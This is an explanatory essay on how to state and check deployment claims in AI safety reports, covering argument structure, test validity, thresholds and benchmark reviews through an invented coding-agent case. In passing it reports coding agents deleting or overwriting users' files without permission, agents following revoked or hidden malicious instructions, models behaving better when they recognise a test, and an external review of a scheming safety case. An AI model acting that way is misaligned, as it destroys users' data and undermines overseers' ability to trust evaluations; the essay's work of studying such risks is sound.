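# Stating and checking the deployment claims in AI safety reports

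## What it means to evaluate a claim and not only a capability

In an AI safety report, a developer presents safety evidence about a model. The best-known type is the system card, which the developer publishes with a particular release. Other types are model reports and risk reports. These reports contain test results, often many of them, and conclusions, such as that the risk of some harm is low, that the safeguards are adequate, and that the developer can release the model to customers.

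Many of the results in AI safety reports come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and usually produce a score. In claim-level evaluation, an assessor starts with one of the report's conclusions, as the developer worded it, and works out whether the evidence supports it or, if not, which narrower version the evidence would support. The conclusions that matter most here are deployment claims, which are statements about how a system will behave, or what harm it could do, once people are using it.

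In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish evaluation from measurement. They use "evaluating" a system to mean making judgements about it that help with a decision, such as whether to deploy it in a given context. Measurements inform those judgements, so a table of scores is not yet an evaluation in this sense.

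### From scores to a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, is a full-size example. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its more than 200 pages address seven areas: the catastrophic risks in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for the most serious dangers), cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model works as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developer and users intend), the model's welfare, and general capabilities.

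The chemical and biological part shows how the company gets from scores to a release, and at every step somebody has to decide what the previous step means. After a series of tests, some automated and some run by people, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, the level it calls CB-2, though it writes that it holds this second judgement "with some uncertainty". It then kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model, released Fable 5.1 to everyone, and limited Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again gave the safeguards as the reason the company could open Fable to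 all users.

Sometimes a developer draws no conclusion from a test. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the variant scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (scores crowd near its ceiling) and because its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the use of simulated people would be an equally good reason to doubt a reassuring score.

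OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, published two days after Anthropic's card, is far shorter but takes a similar approach. OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, its own risk policy, then describes the protections it added and announces the release. Several of the overview's safety conclusions are comparisons with an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, including the conclusion that Astra is better aligned. Part of the evidence is a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. That ratio can support the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but to judge whether Astra is safe enough, a reader also needs the rate itself and some idea of how high a rate is tolerable.

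Anthropic also argues by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, bases part of its risk argument on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, similarly states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Any mistake in the assessment of the older model carries over to an argument of this type. By September Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

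### Two sentences from one result

Take an invented case. A company sells a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a customer's codebase, and worries that the agent might take destructive actions without permission, such as wiping a database or overwriting a colleague's work. The company runs the agent through test T, a set of coding tasks with openings for that sort of damage, and counts the tasks in which damage occurs. Afterwards someone in the company can write either of these:

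- The model scored X on test T.
- The product is safe to release to these users.

The sentence about the score reports a past result, which anyone with the logs can check. The sentence about release is about the product, which has its own instructions, tools and permissions. It also uses a different tense and covers different tasks, and the word "safe" implies a decision about how much damage is acceptable.

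An agent's test score alone does little to establish whether the product is safe. The product could be unsafe despite a perfect score, for instance if the testers gave the agent a disposable copy of the files and customers connect it to live ones. It could also be safe enough with a poor score if it asks a human to confirm each deletion before making it.

### Claim, evidence and warrant

A standard description of this gap in the theory of argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose *The Uses of Argument* (1958) sets out a pattern for how people defend a claim against a challenger. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the model, retell it as a conversation. A speaker asserts a claim, and the challenger asks what it is based on. The speaker offers facts, which Toulmin called data and which in a safety report are the evidence. The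 challenger may accept all of them and still ask, "How do you get there?" The speaker answers with a warrant, a general rule that justifies the step from facts of this sort to claims of this sort. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker has to produce backing for it. Few warrants make a conclusion certain, so the speaker may add a qualifier such as "probably", and may have to name rebuttal conditions, which are circumstances in which the warrant does not apply.

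For the coding agent the parts might look like this:

| Part | The challenger's question | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | | In customers' hands, the agent will rarely take destructive actions without permission |
| Evidence | What have you got to go on? | Its score on test T |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | Agents that rarely do damage on tasks like these rarely do damage in customers' work |
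| Backing | Why do you think that? | Test results for earlier agents matched the logs from their actual use |
| Qualifier | How sure are you? | Probably |
| Rebuttal | When would that fail? | When customers give the agent wider access than the testers did |

Safety reports usually have plenty of material for the evidence row. The warrant and backing rows are harder to fill, and a writer can leave them blank without the text looking incomplete.

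*Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) uses the example of a student called Sue, who correctly answers a logic puzzle about parakeets in a pet shop, a type of question used in the US law school admission test. The claim is that Sue has a high level of analytical reasoning. The warrant is that students with this ability tend to do well on such puzzles, and the backing is a body of studies that correlate test scores with college grades and with ratings of employees' reasoning at work. But the warrant is about how students with a known ability tend to answer, whereas the tester knows only Sue's answer and has to infer her ability from it. Anything else that produces right answers is therefore a rival explanation. Sue may have guessed, since the puzzle offers five options, and a guess starts to look likely if she spent less than ten seconds on it.

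A safety test relies on the same kind of inference. A safe agent would leave the customer's files alone on test T, and this agent did, so the tester infers that it is safe. But an unsafe agent would also leave them alone if the tasks gave it no reason to touch them, or if it gave up before it reached the dangerous step. It might also behave better because it recognised the test. The strength of the inference depends on how well the tester can rule out these other explanations.

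Toulmin also held that the kind of backing an argument needs depends on its field. A statute may be enough in one field, and census figures in another. Critics objected that this would let specialists set whatever standards they liked and leave outsiders no grounds to complain. Hitchcock and Verheij's volume alone contains four attempts to defend Toulmin's model against this objection. The objection applies to some extent to safety reports, where the company that wants to release an AI model often also chooses the tests and decides what they show.

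### Validity belongs to the interpretation

People who design educational and psychological tests discuss the same problem under the name of validity. Their central principle, as stated in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), is that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what the scores mean. Scores depend on the questions, who answers them and the setting, so whether their meaning carries over to other people and settings is always an empirical question. Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including work samples and realistic simulations, and held that the actions people take based on a score also need validating. An agent's results on simulated coding tasks fit that definition of a score.

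*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) applies validation to what scores are taken to mean and how they are used, rather than to the test itself. Kane is the main figure behind argument-based validation, in which the tester writes out the reasoning from the score to the decision and then looks for its weakest step. The testing profession's standards follow the same principle. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, three professional organisations have published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* together since 1966, and the 2014 edition treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. A mathematics test might be used to place a pupil in a course, to support a diploma or to inform a university admission. Evidence that it places pupils well is little help in judging whether it should decide who graduates.

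The *Standards* also require a test's developer to supply evidence for the uses they intend, and anyone who uses the scores for something else to supply evidence for that use. An AI company is often both developer and user, since it builds a test and then relies on the score to justify a release.

Some test theorists object that the definition conflates what a score means with whether a particular use of it is justified. Separating the two is helpful in a safety report, because a company can correctly measure how often its agent takes destructive actions and still wrongly conclude that the rate is low enough.

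The principle entered discussions of AI safety reports only recently. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results without explaining why they indicated safety, and asked the companies to say how they interpreted the numbers and what would change their minds. In September 2025, the Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gave policymakers three questions: what is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? High marks in arithmetic may support the claim that a model can be used as a calculator, but success on Olympiad problems does not establish that a model is intelligent. The brief recommends that, before deployment in critical areas such as healthcare, developers state which claims their tests are meant to support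 and why.

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues turned the idea into an audit procedure called TRACE in *The Evaluation Differential*. The last two letters stand for Claim Evaluation. They chose the name to contrast with capability evaluation because the procedure produces a restricted claim, narrowed to what the evidence supports, instead of a score.

### The case for staying with capabilities

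Evaluators test capabilities partly out of habit, but also because scores can be compared. Several developers can run the same test, an outsider can repeat it, and results collected over the years show a trend. A claim about one company's product, as used by that company's customers, is hard to compare with anything.

Nobody can list in advance everything that customers will build with a model. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves explain that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products, are not built for a single task, so developers test for abilities that should be useful across many. A carefully worded claim about one deployment may be of little use in assessing the next, while the model has the same abilities in both.

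The strongest argument is that the model lacks an ability the harm requires. The model then cannot cause that harm, whoever uses it and however it behaves outside the test, so no forecast of deployment is needed. Anthropic has reasoned this way about a set of hacking exercises. Stein-Perlman quotes the company as holding that models without the relevant skills are unlikely to run autonomous operations or give experts meaningful help, which makes the exercises "effective rule-out evaluations".

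The wording of a claim is also easier to adjust than a number. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that, under their own procedure, developers may reword claims until they pass, and that the vocabulary of restricted claims could make a report look rigorous even if it involved no new testing.

Yet comparability, generality and inability are all claims in their own right, and each needs a warrant. Two scores on one test compare two models only if the testers gave both the same tools, time and number of attempts. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model, as Stein-Perlman points out. (Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.)

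Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. California had companies report the miles their test cars drove and their disengagements, the occasions when a car dropped out of automated driving. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, and the state did not intend the reports for ranking companies, although the figures look like a ranking. The parallel is loose because these are operating records, not capability scores, but in both cases the numbers can be accurate without supporting the comparison.

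The argument about foresight holds only if a general score predicts what will happen in settings nobody has examined, which is a stronger claim than one about a named product. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a valid test is much harder to design for an abstract skill such as reasoning than for a specific task. A developer that cannot foresee how a model will be used can say so and limit its claim to the uses it studied.

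The inability argument is logically valid, so evaluating it means checking its premises. Developers usually infer one of them, "The model lacks the ability," from failed tests. But a model can fail because it lacked a tool, a better prompt or a second attempt. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, can change results enormously. Stein-Perlman reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company counted multiple attempts. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the error can be, not how large it usually is. In the Meta case, the model turned out not to have dangerous abilities, but the company's tests had not justified that conclusion.

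The other premise, that the harm requires the ability, is empirical too. A person with other tools may need only part of what the test measures. The argument also stops applying as models improve and gain the ability. OpenAI's Astra has the hacking abilities in question, and Anthropic judges that its own model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. In those areas the companies have to make deployment claims, based on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

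There is no complete answer to the worry that a claim's wording can be stretched. But reporting a score without a claim does not remove the worry, because readers will then supply their own claim, probably a broader one.

### Where capability evaluation is the right tool

Some claims are about abilities, and a capability test is the right evidence for them. For example, OpenAI defines its Critical cybersecurity threshold by what a model can do, without reference to a product or its users. A model meets the threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world systems. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

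One success shows that a model has an ability, provided it used that ability and did not, say, find the answers somewhere. A hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. This asymmetry suits a developer who wants a trigger for precautions, because the developer can add safeguards as soon as the ability appears, without waiting to learn whether anyone will misuse it. Capability tests are also most of what a developer has early on, before there is a product with instructions, tools and customers to make claims about. Even the inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, holds up where elicitation has been thorough and the model falls short by a wide margin. Anthropic still relies on a version of it for automated AI research, where it judges Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers.

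The company would learn little from a capability test of the coding agent. Deleting files is part of the job customers pay for, so the agent can certainly do it. The company needs to know how often the agent will delete files without being asked.

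## Writing a deployment claim that evidence can support or refute

A safety report on the coding agent might contain the sentence "The agent does not take destructive actions without permission." Readers could take this to mean that the agent never does so, or that it seldom does. A single folder wiped without permission would refute the first reading, and no number of clean tests could establish it. The second reading is compatible with one such incident or ten, because the sentence doesn't state a maximum rate.

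The company could write this instead:

> When professional programmers use version 2.1 of the agent and give it access to their files, it takes a destructive action without permission in at most 0.1% of tasks.

This is a threshold claim, which places the rate of a behaviour in deployment above or below a stated value (here, below). It sounds worse than the original because it implies that the agent may sometimes do damage, but enough tests or records of customers' work could show whether it is true.

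Lin and colleagues recommend writing the claim first and then asking what evidence it needs. They think evaluators often start instead from whatever data they already have.

### Why "safe", "robust" and "low risk" need rewriting

Calling an agent "safe" doesn't specify the harm, who might suffer it, or how much of it the writer would tolerate. Two people can read the same log, which shows one lost file in a thousand tasks, and agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether the agent is safe.

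A claim that a system is "robust" should specify what the system is robust to, because an agent can cope well with misspelt instructions and still obey malicious text hidden in a web page. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies relevant to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They warn that two teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim".

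"Low risk" combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and it has no unit. When Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, readers could tell that the assessment had gone up, but not by how much.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues collected 74 claims from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed intended to meet. They worded one requirement as "GPT-5 shall be fair". The card supported it with raw results from a single bias benchmark and did not define fairness, so a reader could not tell which score would have counted as unfair. Another requirement, for ongoing research into users' emotional dependence on the model, was a plan for the company, so no behaviour of the model could fulfil or violate it.

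A company can use a vague word such as "safe" to describe its agent at the top of a report if the reader can find the testable claims the word stands for. Lee and colleagues, for example, treat "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments" as a placeholder for more specific claims beneath it.

### What the claim has to specify

"The agent" is too vague a subject for a deployment claim, which has to specify the model's version, the safeguards and the scaffold. The scaffold is everything built around the model in a product: the system prompt, tools, memory, retrieval and interface. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate a system's identity (its name, its version, whether someone has fine-tuned it) from its operational context, such as its settings, tools and computing budget.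 Both belong in the claim, because the same model poses a different hazard when it has permission to delete files.

Even an exact version name may not identify the system that was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim unbound when a later reader cannot trace the name back to the configuration that evaluators tested. Over two months they sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names and recorded the identifier that OpenAI returned for the configuration behind each response. No name was stable across the 69,600 observations. Even the most stable, a dated version, which users treat as fixed, returned 37 different identifiers, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI does not document precisely what the identifier means, so many of these changes may have no bearing on safety, but an outsider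 cannot tell which ones do. If the company rents its model from another developer, it should at least record when it ran each test and with what settings.

The next part of the claim is the behaviour, with a scoring rule for recognising it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, marks a run for deletion if at least one file from the original repository is missing at the end and the user did not request its removal. A program can check most of this by comparing two lists of files. But a rule that covers only missing project files would overlook much of the damage that users report. In the user reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the most common harmful operation, at 44%, was writing, for example replacing source code with placeholders or cutting a file to zero bytes. About 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project.

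The author must also decide whether a loss counts if the user can undo it. Of the reports in the same study that gave this information, 40% described losses that were wholly or partly unrecoverable. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a definition that covers permanent deletion but not moving things to a recoverable trash. Its examples also mention temporary files, and services that an agent only stops or pauses, and an author has to decide whether each of these counts. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) has a finer scale with four classes of action: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible. The company could count the last two as destructive.

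"Without permission" is harder to define. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines authorised actions as those the user's request allows "explicitly or implicitly". In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder that holds junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file. Few people would say the user had agreed to that, but a scorer needs some rule for what a casual request implies.

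Even explicit approval can leave it unclear what the user agreed to. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's recorded actions with the user's recorded consent. If the agent deletes files through a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the check can establish whether the user approved the command, but not which files the command will delete or whether the user agreed to lose each one. So whoever writes the deployment claim has to decide whether approving a command means approving its effects.

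Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how testers try to bring out the harm, how they sample and how they score. For example, a stricter scorer will report a higher rate for an unchanged model.

A measured failure rate depends on the users and tasks in the test as much as on the scoring. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held revoked instructions. In scenarios with an explicit rule against the unsafe action, the agents took it in 12.9% of trials, but the rate was 46.1% in the scenario about deleting backups and 4.6% across the other four. A test with more backup tasks would have given the same agents a higher overall rate. The company's claim therefore has to describe the mix of work its customers give the agent, and a test has to reflect that mix.

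The claim also needs a denominator, because the same amount of damage looks smaller when counted per command than per task. If the agent runs about 50 commands in a typical task, one destructive action per thousand tasks is a rate of 0.1% per task but only 0.002% per command.

The direction of safety, which is whether a higher value is safer or riskier, is obvious for destructive actions. It is less obvious for a measure such as how often the agent asks for confirmation, because users who see too many requests may approve them without reading them. The assessor needs the direction to know which end of the uncertainty range to compare with the threshold. The confidence level sets how much risk of error the author accepts when generalizing from a sample. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, provided the sample is representative.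 This does not mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

Finally, the claim should expire. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence a review date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a new model might invalidate one test result but not another. The scheme is a specification, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions. Harm can also appear after the claim expires. If a coding agent deletes a backup in March, for example, the deletion may do no harm until someone needs the backup in June. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They consider several timing problems, including growth in the agent's capabilities while the claim is in force and code that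 has already shipped in products.

### Using a claim specification record

Vishwarupe and colleagues start their audit procedure with a claim specification record. The auditor quotes the original claim, then writes down the behaviour, scoring function, direction of safety, logical form, deployment context, source of evidence and model version. The record is designed for checking claims, but an author can also fill one in while drafting, before running any tests. Any field the author can't fill in is a detail missing from the claim. The version below adds fields for confidence and period.

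| Field | Entry for the coding agent | What the author had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | "The agent does not take destructive actions without permission" | Whether "does not" meant never or seldom |
| System | Version 2.1 with its standard system prompt, tools and safeguards | Whether to cover customers who change the settings |
| Behaviour | Deleting or overwriting data that the user cannot restore automatically, when the request did not call for it | Whether recoverable losses count, and whether approving a command means approving its effects |
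| Scoring rule | Software compares files and databases before and after each task, and a reviewer checks every loss against the request | Whether software alone could judge permission |
| Users and tasks | Professional programmers' ordinary work, with file access | Whether to include beginners, and what makes up one task |
| Direction | A lower rate is safer | Whether any benefit could justify a higher rate |
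| Form and threshold | Threshold: at most 0.1% of tasks | How much damage is tolerable |
| Confidence | 95% | How large a risk to take of passing an agent that is over the limit |
| Period | Until a date printed in the report, or until the company changes the model, prompt, tools or safeguards | How soon customers' work might change |
| Evidence | Test T, then logs from customers' use | Whether the tasks in test T resemble that work |

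Several of these decisions, such as leaving out recoverable losses and perhaps leaving out beginners, could bring the rate below 0.1% without any change to the agent. Both exclusions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the finished claim will not know about them, so the record of decisions should accompany the claim.

Adding conditions makes a claim more precise, but the claim then covers fewer customers. A company could end up with a well-supported claim about a way of working that hardly anyone follows. This claim gives no assurance to a customer who connects the agent to a live server with altered settings.

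### The logical forms

Vishwarupe and colleagues list four forms of deployment claim: existence, bound, prevalence and threshold. Safety reports also make many claims of inability and comparison, and each form needs different evidence.

| Form | Example | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent can delete a production database without permission at least once | One confirmed case that others can reproduce | Proof that it is impossible, for instance because the agent has no route to the database |
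| Inability | The agent cannot delete files outside the project folder | A barrier that holds under inspection and attack, or failure despite thorough elicitation | One success |
| Bound | The agent's rate of destructive actions in customers' work is no higher than its rate on test T | Good grounds for thinking that test T provokes the behaviour at least as much as real work does | Records of real work with a clearly higher rate |
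| Prevalence | The agent takes destructive actions in about 0.05% of customers' tasks | A representative sample, large enough to give a narrow range around 0.05% | A representative sample whose range excludes 0.05% |
| Threshold | The agent takes destructive actions in at most 0.1% of customers' tasks | A representative sample whose upper confidence limit is 0.1% or less | A representative sample whose lower confidence limit is above 0.1% |
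| Comparison | Version 2.1 takes destructive actions no more often than version 2.0 | Both versions on the same tasks, with any increase smaller than a margin fixed beforehand | The same test, with an increase clearly beyond the margin |

The claim that a model can produce a harmful output and the claim that it can't are opposites, so the asymmetry between successes and failures in capability tests applies to both. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds that the model can produce the output under at least one form of elicitation. If a test procedure has a 2% chance of a false positive, a reproduced success multiplies those odds by 50. When the output is rare, a test that finds no harmful output barely changes the odds, however many prompts the testers used.

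Whether evidence supports an inability claim depends heavily on the claim's wording. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers found moderate support for narrow claims about the behaviours the tests measured, but only weak support for the stronger claims that the models lacked scheming abilities to a degree relevant to deployment.

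Inability is much easier to show when it comes from the scaffold. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that designers impose, such as blocking a system's access to outside databases, from limits within the model. If the operating system denies the agent access to anything outside the project folder, the company can inspect the permissions and try to get round them instead of having to argue that a coding model is unable to delete a file.

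Bound and threshold claims both put an upper limit on a rate. The limit comes from a test result in a bound claim and from a decision about what is acceptable in a threshold claim. An unrepresentative test can still support a bound claim. If testers fill test T with temptations to delete things, its result is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary work but may be a sound upper limit on it.

Evidence can also leave a threshold claim neither supported nor refuted. Srivastava calls such a claim unresolved and warns against treating it as safe. For example, two hundred clean tasks would leave the coding agent's claim unresolved, because an agent with five times the permitted rate would complete them all cleanly more than a third of the time.

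Developers often make comparative claims. Of the 22 requirements that Khuu and colleagues inferred from the GPT-5 card, nine refer to previous models. Any mistake in assessing the baseline carries over to the comparison. Yet Lee and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed frequently claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how well the baseline itself had been assured. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, including human performance, so two claims of "no added risk" may mean very different things.

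Small margins also add up. Suppose the company accepts any new version whose rate is at most 0.05 percentage points higher than the last one's. The agent's rate could rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in four releases, even if every claim that a new version was within the margin of the last one was true.

### Who chooses the threshold, and when

The company should set the threshold before it tests the agent. If it waits and the rate turns out to be 0.3%, someone can choose 0.5% as the limit and justify it afterward. Srivastava counts a claim about a rate as supported only if the threshold was set first, and Vishwarupe and colleagues want auditors to specify in advance both the threshold and which direction counts as safe. The company should also set the scoring rule and choose the tasks before testing, because changing either afterward can just as easily make a failed claim appear supported.

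Kaur shows that evaluators can calculate before a test what they could claim if it found no failures. A company that can afford only a few hundred tasks will learn that it cannot support a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, and it may be tempted to pick a looser one. Srivastava would have the company first set the limit according to its tolerance for risk, then work out how many tests it needs. If it cannot afford that many, it should report the claim as unresolved.

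Fixing the number early gives only partial protection, because a company that has watched version 2.0 for a year can choose a limit it already expects version 2.1 to meet. A company may also have a good reason to change a rule after testing has begun, for instance if scorers discover that the rule counts the removal of empty folders. In that case the report can give the result under both the old and new rules and explain the change.

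Choosing the right number is a harder problem because a test cannot determine it. A test might show that the agent's rate is about 0.08%, but whether that is acceptable depends on what people lose, what they gain from the agent, and whether the people who lose are also the ones who gain. If ten programmers each give the agent 20 tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% means about one destructive action every working week. A team with good backups might accept that in return for the time saved, but a hospital's software department probably would not.

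Other industries have put numbers on such judgements. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI models more often define their limits by capability. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places a model at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of threat scenarios. For a catastrophe that has never happened, stating a threshold in words may be more honest than inventing a probability. Assessors still need a rule for applying the threshold, such as which other tools to assume the attacker has.

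The developer knows the system best, but it also profits from a lenient limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in defining deployment conditions. They warn that if the developer alone decides what counts as normal use, an audit may simply authorise what the developer was already prepared to do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends setting thresholds through deliberation among several stakeholder groups, with a safety margin for estimation errors. With such a margin, the coding company might require a measured upper limit of 0.05% to claim 0.1%.

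How much outside involvement is reasonable depends on who would bear the harm. Professional customers who risk mainly their own files can look at the company's figure and negotiate a stricter one or refuse the product, but the people whose records are in a customer's database cannot, since they may not know that the agent exists. Under the 0.1% limit, losing their records also counts the same as losing an afternoon of a programmer's work. The company could write a second claim, with a much lower threshold, for irreversible damage to other people's data, and ask someone other than its customers or its own staff to help set that threshold.

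## Checking what a test result shows about a model's abilities

Before the coding company compares any result with its 0.1% limit, it has to check that test T measures what the claim is about. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues' *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the paper behind their Stanford policy brief, describes five kinds of validity, each of which can be put as a question about the test.

| Validity | Question | How test T could fall short |
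|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Every task tempts the agent to delete files, and none tempts it to overwrite them |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted standard, or predict one? | Agents with good scores go on to destroy as much customer data as agents with bad scores |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | The agent does no damage because it can't handle the test's command format |
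| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The test projects are small and tidy, and customers' projects are neither |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Customers see a good score and stop making backups |

Messick treated all of these as aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues separate them because a test can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If scores on test T had predicted the losses recorded in customers' logs for several years, the company could rely on the scores without settling whether the test measures caution, obedience or skill.

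How much each question matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria, which can be measured directly (such as the share of tasks in which the agent destroys data), from constructs, which are abstract (such as carefulness). If a claim is about the criterion the test measured, the main worries are content and external validity. If it is about a different criterion, the tester also has to show that the measured criterion predicts it. A claim about a construct needs all five kinds of validity, and construct validity is usually the hardest to establish.

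Psychologists check whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure partly by comparing it with other tests. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different qualities (discriminant validity). To know which tests ought to agree, psychologists need a theory of how the qualities relate to one another and to observable results. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out such a theory for AI. As a result, an evaluator who sees a model reason well about physics has no agreed basis for predicting how well it will reason about psychology.

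### One score and three claims

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. In their policy brief, Salaudeen and colleagues consider which claims a high score on GPQA would support.

The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. They find that GPQA mostly supports this claim. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge. The brief also says that GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but the longer paper calls this unverified because it had no comparison with other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's caution seems right, so even the narrowest claim should probably be limited to questions much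 like GPQA's.

A second claim is that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences. GPQA only partly supports this claim, because it has no questions on medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. Choosing from listed answers may also take less analysis than producing one. Evidence that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams would strengthen the support, and so would a record of how high-scoring models later performed in scientific work.

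GPQA gives little support to the broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason. A model could do well by remembering facts. To try to separate reasoning from knowledge, GPQA compared models with people who could search Google, but those people worked under time limits, which made the questions harder for a reason unrelated to reasoning. To support the claim, an evaluator would need to test several types of reasoning, including some outside science, such as logic puzzles, and check the scores against other reasoning tests.

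Salaudeen and colleagues describe their grades as subjective and based them only on evidence in the original GPQA paper. Another assessor might well grade the second claim differently, but the same score clearly supports these three claims to different degrees.

Even the narrowest claim relies on an assumption about errors. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference about ability and that evaluators seldom state the theory behind it. Most use the simplest theory, in which an observed score is the true score plus random error. Random errors cancel out over many questions, so the average approaches the true score. Jo and Wilson think a more realistic model for AI would be

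$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the result on question $i$, $\theta_i$ is the model's true ability on it and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The other terms are systematic: $s$ is the effect of how the question is worded, $r$ the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and $g$ the effect of context such as the system prompt. If the settings and the system prompt stay the same throughout a test, adding questions does nothing to cancel their effects. Suppose the testers' system prompt makes the coding agent more cautious than customers' prompts do. Running ten thousand tasks instead of one thousand would then give the company a more precise figure for the wrong thing.

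### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how often benchmark designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. A team of 29 specialists then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

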